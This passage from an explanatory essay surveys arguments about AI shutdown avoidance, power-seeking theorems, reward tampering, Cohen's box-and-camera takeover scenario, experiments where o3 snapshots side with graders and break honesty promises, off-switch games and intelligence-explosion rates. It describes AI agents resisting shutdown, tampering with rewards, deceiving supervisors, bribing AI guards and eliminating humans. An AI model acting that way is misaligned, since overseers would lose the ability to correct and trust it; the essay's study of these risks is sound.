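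Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited any of the states ahead, so its training places no limits on how much it values them, and rearranging their rewards gives a goal that fits the training just as well. The same swapping argument therefore applies. If the agent is patient enough and can carry on to n states that it can keep returning to, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each family of rearrangements. With three such states, the fraction is again 3/4.

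So training that makes an agent behave perfectly on every example does not remove the tendency if the agent can learn nothing about the new situation from those examples. This condition is very demanding, because no state from training can be reachable from the new situation and the shutdown state must also be new. The result therefore does not cover an agent that learned during training to accept being switched off. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training, and that no state has a negative reward. They call for further work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

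The random choice matters most. Learning systems usually apply some of what they have learned to unfamiliar situations, so a model that has learned to stop when asked in one setting may well stop in another. It may also carry over worse behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as replacing the idealisation of optimality with that of compatibility with training, and calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

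### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney looks for a more general result that does not depend on rewards accumulating step by step. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

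He then asks what an expected utility maximiser would do if its values were random. He expresses ignorance about those values through three conditions: swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely agent, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent does not value every outcome the same. His first four propositions compare two paths, one of which offers a larger set of lotteries in some sense.

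- Proposition 1: if one path offers every lottery that the other does and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to.
- Proposition 2: if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because it can always shift a little probability towards an outcome it prefers.
- Proposition 3: if the larger set only contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, with some outcomes exchanged, the agent is at least as likely to choose it. It need not be more likely, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have taken that path anyway.
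- Proposition 4: if the larger set extends in every direction beyond such a copy, the agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

Survival is an example of Proposition 1. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for resources is weaker, since Tarsney has to assume, as an idealisation, that they help with every possible end.

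An agent might also accept some risk to gain power. In the situation Proposition 2 describes, the more powerful position is worth strictly more to the agent, so the agent would still choose it if the chance of a bad outcome were small enough. But real choices seldom fit these comparisons neatly, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will prefer. Tarsney's proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. Path A lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. Path B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

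An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. On path A it rules out the bad outcome and is sure of getting 1. On path B it can get at most 5/6 on average, because the bad outcome still has a 1/6 chance. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Path A gives it a 1/3 chance of the outcome it wants, and path B gives it a 1/2 chance.

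| Agent | Path A: rule out one outcome | Path B: favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the best one. Under Tarsney's conditions, almost all random agents could be the first type or almost all could be the second, so the conditions do not show which path a random agent is more likely to choose. Predicting that requires knowing more about the agent's goals.

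This problem matters less if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position can be better for any kind of agent. Both agents in the table could then get 1. Because expected value changes smoothly, nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

Even so, an agent might not seek absolute power. Suppose both paths remain available, and a failed attempt at absolute power is worth 0. The agent that is hard to please can get 1/2 without making the attempt, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than even. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 on path A, so it has no reason to take the risk. Tarsney therefore expects power to tempt most such agents when almost complete control is a realistic prospect, unless they already expect a very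 good outcome or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The results predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Which of these worlds future systems will face depends on capability.

As Tarsney defines power, one agent can have it without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's power is more likely to reduce another's, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for future work.

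He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random values. He argues that a default tendency matters because developers may find it hard to be confident they have removed it before releasing a system. This use of the mathematics is more modest than treating 3/4 as a forecast, and it is less vulnerable to Thorstad's objections, but it still depends on a separate argument that alignment is difficult.

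### Gallow's more sceptical results

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses similar tools and reaches a less worrying conclusion. He also assumes that an agent's desires are random, although he thinks a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things it might want. He then asks whether the agent is more likely to choose some of its available options than it would be if it picked at random.

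Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's present desires.

The bias towards later choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more of the possible plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan will probably start by playing.

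Another of his results is that, for any two complete plans, a random agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is compatible with the theorems about power, as the robot case shows. Any given room beats switching off for exactly half of the reward assignments. But staying on gives the robot three rooms to choose from, and at least one of them beats switching off for 3/4 of assignments. An action can therefore be likely even though no particular plan that begins with it has an advantage. Predicting whether an agent will resist shutdown requires comparing its possible first moves, and Turner's and Tarsney's results are more informative about this than a comparison of single plans.

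Gallow is more persuasive about costs. He agrees with Thorstad that useful things are not always worth pursuing. Some people told him that acquiring resources and technology would cost a superintelligence much less. He replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so they are already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. If a robot wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources wastes time.

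He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, and that learning more about the danger will require careful empirical work. Tarsney does not really disagree, because his results concern what an agent would do when one option clearly offers more power and do not establish how often real systems will face such a choice.

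### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Tarsney and Gallow assume that agents maximise expected utility. Turner and colleagues' first theorems cover a special case, agents that maximise discounted or average reward. Turner and Tadepalli relax the expected-utility assumption, but many of their examples still involve ranking outcomes by a single number. If capable AI systems do not choose in this way, the results may not apply to them.

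The usual defence of the assumption is Omohundro's point that others can exploit an agent that violates it, leaving the agent certain to be worse off. On this argument, training penalises such losses, so sufficiently capable systems will avoid them. Tarsney uses the assumption because it is standard in the field, but doubts this argument for it.

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that the need to avoid exploitation does not establish that an advanced system will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, argues that people often misdescribe the theorems they cite to support that conclusion. The theorems show that an agent acts like an expected utility maximiser if its preferences meet certain conditions, but they do not show that every agent which fails a condition will suffer sure losses.

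Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to violate this condition. Someone might have no preference between working as a lawyer and working as a musician, and still have none after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make her prefer the law job.

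This gap in her preferences could leave her open to exploitation. She could swap the better-paid law job for the music job, and then swap that for the law job at the original salary. She would object to neither trade, but would end up $100 worse off. She can avoid this loss, without filling the gap in her preferences, if she never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

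Thornley proposes using such gaps to make AI systems easier to switch off, by training an agent to have preferences between courses of events in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between those in which it shuts down at different times. The agent could still try to do its work well while it was running. In the robot case, it would rank the three rooms but have no preference between any of them and being switched off, even if a room's reward were raised. The calculation that gave 3/4 would not apply, because it requires all four states to be on a single scale.

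If the robot were exactly indifferent, a slightly better room would give it a reason to avoid the shutdown door. A gap in its preferences avoids this problem, but an agent with no preference might still resist shutdown by chance. Thornley therefore adds that the agent should be unwilling to give up anything to change when it shuts down. Resisting almost always means giving up something, if only a little time or effort that could have gone into the task.

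If the proposal works, a capable agent could pursue its objective competently without a reason to resist being switched off. The proposal does not depend on the agent sharing human values, which makes it attractive if those values are hard to instil. But training must produce a particular pattern of preferences and preserve it while the system also learns to complete long tasks that an early shutdown would interrupt.

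## What systems trained on a reward learn to pursue

Training gives developers much less precise control over a system's preferences than Thornley's proposal requires. A reward rule scores only the system's behaviour, and that behaviour may come from a goal the designers would hate.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, a problem called misspecification. Thorstad describes an agent meant to water tomatoes. Its designers gave it more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This met its stated objective perfectly, but the tomatoes dried out.

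Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it, and that this is a common source of such errors. For example, a gardener who wants ripe tomatoes might reward watering and end up with drowned plants.

A reward can cause trouble even if it only leaves some things out and gets nothing badly wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising an agent's expected score on the proxy can never lower its expected score on the true reward. The paper shows that leaving out terms, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy.

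In other cases, called goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Thorstad's example is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and in levels with many keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A more accurate reward would not have helped, but more varied training might have, because an agent that hoarded spare keys would then have scored badly.

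In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen, a researcher, argues that mistakes like this limit how capable an agent can become. A better agent would consider several explanations of what earns reward, test them, and change its behaviour when one failed. Cohen worries about what such an agent would discover.

### The box and the camera

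Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give an argument that applies even if the reward is perfect. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward and plans to collect as much as possible over a long future.

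Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has experienced. The box hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera sees. The camera has always had a clear view of the box, so the two numbers have always matched, and the agent cannot tell which hypothesis is correct from more data of the same kind.

People could try to teach the agent the difference by holding a false number in front of the camera and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But Cohen points out that this evidence would still fit a slightly changed camera hypothesis, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button.

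The agent can test this by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Cohen and Hutter's summary of the argument in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains that the agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward, so the box hypothesis is false. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis this way, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

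Whether the test is worthwhile depends mainly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and it gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance. If that hypothesis is right, the agent could get 1 at every step instead of 0.6. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, far more than the 0.6 given up. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.02, which is less than 0.6.

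An agent that has learned this wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. It could easily cover the lens, but people might uncover it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it. Some risk would remain, such as a comet strike, and the agent could always reduce it a little by spending more energy on defences. People also need energy, for example to grow food. Cohen thinks such an agent would interfere only if it expected to win, since people would notice a half-hearted attempt and switch it off.

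Using other AI systems as guards might not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also pursue their own reward, the more advanced agent could offer to secure it for them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. Hypotheses: the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of possible sources of its reward.
2. Planning: it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
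3. No strong bias: it does not begin by treating the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Cheap tests: experimenting costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Opportunity: some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. Superiority: a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, including humanity, in any contest it is possible to win.

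The assumptions can fail. A chess program would probably violate the third, because the theory "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and people who might tamper with it. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates the second.

Unlike Cohen's agent, today's language models normally receive reward only in training, so a released model has no incoming reward to protect. Cohen replies that agents that cannot see any reward once in use will be of limited value for some tasks. Even in training, it is doubtful that a model plans as Cohen's agent does or loses little reward by running tests, because developers usually score each attempt separately. The model therefore has little reason to give up reward now for reward in a later attempt.

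The assumption about bias may or may not hold. Language models are trained on so much text about what people mean that the intended explanation may come easily to them, but they are also trained on a lot of text about scoring scripts. The first assumption looks safest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) reports that early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. The last two assumptions concern capability and need different evidence.

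### Tampering with the reward

Reward tampering is when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the scoring program from tampering with the information it receives, such as by covering a camera. They don't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the reward process alone, as a boat did when it drove in circles for points.

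Their main example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user who wants diamonds in a goal area. By mistake, the scoring program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects them all.

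One solution is for the agent to judge every plan by its current scoring program. It then gains nothing by changing the program, because points from a different program don't count under the current one. But such an agent may avoid the user if it foresees being corrected, since after the correction it would stop collecting rocks. This is a small example of Omohundro's argument about stable goals. Everitt and colleagues address the problem with an agent that plans as if its current scoring program would always guide its actions. That agent has no reason to avoid the user, even though a visit will change what it does. In another design, the agent treats the user's corrections as information about what she wants.

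| How the agent plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, collects both |
| Uses its present scoring program and foresees corrections | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Uses its present scoring program and ignores future corrections | Accepts correction, collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user wants | Visits the user early, collects diamonds |

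These results require assumptions that may not hold outside the grid. For example, the scoring program must not affect the world except through the agent's choices. Otherwise, an agent might change its objective to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent optimises the objective its designers give it, but training on a reward may not produce such an agent.

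### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that it is a mistake to treat reward as a trained agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's neural network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may work out that the button causes the reward. But training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, and it has never acted for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button.

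Turner argues that training a system for high reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, an agent that wants red objects scores as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim. A robot that cared about tidy rooms would have a reason not to press its reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing, and the rooms would stay untidy.

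When asked about this in the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must use something it observes, such as the score, to work out what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any human without trying to. He thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and selects only on what happens in real lives. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in situations that have not happened yet.

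Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different kinds of AI system. Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world, while Cohen's agent uses such a model to predict its reward and plan how to obtain it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

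Even if Turner's objection is correct, the danger remains. His colleague Quintin Pope, quoted in a note to the essay, thinks an AI system would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent training from changing its values. The tidy robot would then resist correction so that it would keep valuing tidiness.

In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that the cheating now seen in language models consists almost entirely of unintended solutions to tasks. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward code, Claude rewrote it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But Turner acknowledges that he wrongly assumed a system would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about it before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning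 can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that training will not produce one spontaneously.

A commenter on that essay suggests an intermediate possibility, in which models such as o3 try to "solve the task" but have learned a version of the task that is closer to what the tests reward than to what people intend. This is hard to check by observation, because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' goals will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

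Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model follows the user's preference or the grader's. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, with one copy's documents making the opposite claims about the grader from the other's. In one pair, for example, the documents described users and graders as preferring different styles of code. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured whose preference the code followed. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

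They applied this to snapshots of o3 taken during capabilities training, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

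This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks a grader wants. It is weaker evidence for Cohen's conclusion, because the experiments measured whose preference a model followed. They did not show that the model would take control of the grading or that it valued approval for its own sake.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

The cancer question that Thorstad put to GPT-4o comes from an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligence reads all the medical literature within hours. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test its ideas.

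Thorstad reports a reply from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad agrees. He accepts that a goal written as a formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, could go badly wrong, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need such primitive instructions.

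Thorstad makes a similar point about misgeneralisation. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests was a simple system trained on one game. Any current language model can explain why that behaviour is a mistake, and he expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems train in more varied environments.

This objection works well against stories in which a machine does harm because it takes its instructions literally. A model's grasp of instructions also helps its developers, who can build on its existing idea of what people want. But a system can understand what people intend and still do something else, as o3 did when it cheated. A model must know how both honest and dishonest people behave to predict text well, and that knowledge does not determine which of them it will act like.

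Højmark and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model had promised its supervisor it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. One copy of a late o3 snapshot had learned from the invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. It broke the promise 87% of the time. Another copy had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing, and it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot could keep the promise, and its reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict, but its behavior depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward.

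The snapshots had no safety training, so these figures don't estimate how the released o3 behaves. Safety training might make a model care about honesty, or it might just teach the model that graders reward honesty in situations like this one. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility because good behaviour in tests would then give little assurance about how the model behaves when it expects no grader, or one it can fool.

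### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers could instead build an agent that treats people's instructions and reactions as evidence of what they want, like the robot in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how valuable it would be to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

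Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0.5

If the person knows the true value, she will allow the action when it is worth +2 and veto it when it is worth −4. Waiting is therefore worth

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

The robot gains 1 by leaving its off switch working, because her decision gives it information. A random power cut would have no such value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

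The more confident a robot is that an action is good, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate from a person who decides whether to allow it. Suppose the action is worth 2 if good and −4 if bad, and not acting is worth 0. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.75, acting at once is worth 0.5. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting for their decision is worth 1.5 − 2.5e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot instead gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 1.94 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 1.98, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain would gain nothing even from a perfect judge.

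Later work extends the result to more kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will defer.

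Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another way for the incentive to fail. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. This problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows.

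Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent uncertain about its objective never observes the true one, so its designers must correctly specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative. It may also assign such a high value to information that it interrogates the user by force.

The largest gap is between the game and current training. The robot in the game already aims to give the person what she wants, and is unsure only what that is. A model that had learned to seek a grader's approval could be very uncertain about what people want and still have no reason to defer to them.

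### Other remedies and their costs

Cohen and colleagues discuss a related remedy, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to infer people's goals by observing their actions. Cohen thinks the problem of the box and the camera can return here. The agent is meant to conclude that people act to achieve things in the world. But their recorded actions also enter human-like behaviour into the agent's computer, so the agent might conclude that people act in order to produce those records. It would then have reason to take over the computer and ensure that such records continue to be entered. Cohen concedes that an agent may find this explanation less plausible than the camera hypothesis.

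A more direct solution is to make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about its next few rewards and has little reason to pursue a long plan to gain power. It is hard to decide how far ahead the agent can safely look, especially if it could tamper with the clock that marks the end of its period. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about reward it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator to get a better score, but it would have no reason to influence what happens after she leaves. The drawback is that the agent's work is useful only to the extent that the operator can understand it.

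Cohen has also worked on risk-averse agents. Such an agent considers many models of the world that fit its experience and picks the plan whose worst predicted result, across all the models, is best. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid anything radically new, including a takeover, because at least one model would predict a disaster. But too much pessimism could keep it from improving on its mentor. Cohen expects such an agent could still outperform people, though he developed the theory for an idealised agent.

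Cohen would most like developers to use only imitation learning, which trains a system to do what a person would do. No human has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator should not either. Some researchers dispute this, and accurate imitation offers no obvious way to surpass human ability. Companies want better results than imitation gives, so they add reinforcement learning to text prediction, which is close to imitation.

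Quantilisation is a compromise between imitation and maximising reward. The system imitates how a person acts in, for example, the best 10% of cases. This is risky if the imitation is imperfect and designers set the percentage too low. An imitator that is slightly unsure what people do might assign a one-in-a-million chance to a harmful action that no person would take but that would score extremely well. If designers ask for the best trillionth of behaviour, that action can fill the entire selection, and the system is in effect maximising reward again. Cohen has worked on an imitator that assigns no probability to actions it cannot confidently attribute to a person, and asks for another demonstration instead.

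## How fast and how broadly AI systems learn

Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that has learned a bad goal in training, provided they find out in time. OpenAI did not find out why its models mentioned goblins too often until the next model already had the habit, but this hardly mattered because the habit was harmless. The argument for loss of control concerns a system that becomes able to resist correction before anyone notices that it needs it. If a system took ten years to go from mediocre hacker to unbeatable one, its developers would have many chances to catch bad behaviour while they could still stop it, but they might have none if it took three months.

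The breadth of a system's skills also affects whether it could escape human control. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, but it poses no such risk because it can only make legal moves. A system trying to escape would probably have to do several things well, such as breaking into computers, paying for the ones it runs on and avoiding suspicion, because weakness in any one of them could expose it.

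### Four kinds of fast learning

"Fast learning" can mean learning from few examples, thinking quickly, copying what one system has learned to many others, or using AI to build better AI. Current systems are much better at some of these than at others.

Developers train language models on trillions of words, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. A finished model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its instructions, without further training, but it does so unevenly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the chart style used at Epoch AI, the research group where they work. The model produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple one.

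Thinking speed is a clearer advantage, though it shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. In an interview with METR, one Anthropic researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or two to program, and that they now test far more ideas with AI help. Brinsa (2026) reports this in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* but points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

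A company can run a trained AI model on as many computers as it can afford, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. A surgeon, by contrast, spends years teaching a colleague what she knows, and then has to start again with the next one. Copying makes slow training much less of a handicap, since the developer pays for it only once, but it also means that every copy has the same faults.

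### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described how AI could improve AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any system could do it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

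Good's argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without people, but it leaves out how fast. Each machine might design a better successor but take twice as long as its predecessor did, because the easy improvements are gone. Improvement would then slow down rather than explode, and people would have more time to react at each step.

### When progress speeds itself up

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much better software gets with more research. Suppose that software quality S grows as cumulative research R to the power r:

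S = R^r

Here r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research, R, doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software quality doubles the speed of research. Research then accumulates at a rate of R^r, and the time it takes to grow from R₁ to R₂ is the integral of 1/R^r from R₁ to R₂.

With r = 2, growing from 1 to 2 takes 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 time units, and growing from 2 to 4 takes 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. With r = 0.5, the same two doublings take 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, and 2(2 − √2), or about 1.17.

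| r | First doubling of research | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |

The doublings come faster over time if r is above 1 and more slowly if it is below 1. With r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than one time unit, which would mean infinite research within that unit. That is impossible, so in practice the equation predicts only that progress would speed up until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, limited it. If r is below 1, AI systems would still improve without human help, but each doubling would take longer than the last, giving people more time to notice problems.

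To estimate r, researchers divide the growth of software quality by the growth of cumulative research. They usually measure quality by how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast this efficiency grows, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The estimates range from 1.5 to 2 doublings a year.

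The amount of research is harder to measure. If cumulative research has doubled once a year, those figures put r between 1.5 and 2. If it has doubled twice a year, r is between 0.75 and 1, which suggests that an explosion would die out. The growth rate depends on whether one counts staff, salaries or experiments, and nobody outside the companies has good data on any of them.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. These estimates are not enough evidence to be confident that self-improvement will explode or that it won't.

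### Harder ideas, limited chips and slow experiments

In a separate paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites computer chips, where keeping up the usual rate of improvement took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This is a good objection to the assumption that steady research brings steady progress, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about every two years over that period, or grew by roughly 35% a year, while research increased 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for every doubling of research, even as ideas were getting harder to find. The chip industry also built increasingly expensive factories in those years,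 so research alone may not account for all of the growth in density.

Thorstad also points out that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. If the same is true of intelligence, software efficiency might grow quickly while AI systems gain new capabilities rather slowly, and those capabilities are what matter for control.

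Erdil's doubts are more about computing power. In *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), he argues that AI research has needed more and more computing power for experiments, as well as more effort. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used to share, they may spend most of their time waiting to use them. If half of a project's time goes to experiments that AI cannot shorten, doing the rest instantly only doubles the project's speed.

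Something similar may already be happening with code. AI has greatly increased how much code companies write, but a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research need not speed up as much. One commenter reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers' work can replace computing power. They applied two versions of a model to the same data on four leading AI companies. In one version, researchers' work and computing power replace each other easily, but in the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models, each is of little use without the other.

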